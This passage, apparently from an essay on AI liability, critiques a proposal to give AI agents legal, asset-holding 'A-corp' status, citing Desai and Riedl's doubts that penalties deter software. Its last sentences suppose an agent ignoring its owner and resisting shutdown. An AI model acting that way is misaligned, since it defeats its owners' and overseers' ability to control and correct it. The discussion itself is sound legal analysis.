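The proposal would shift little of the loss to developers, because the A-corp pays first and its owner will often be the operator. It also depends on AI systems obeying the law to protect their resources. Desai and Riedl doubt that software responds to penalties as people do. Even if it does, the penalties would discourage an agent from harming strangers, but not necessarily from ignoring its owner. An agent with money and goals of its own might have more reason to resist being shut down.
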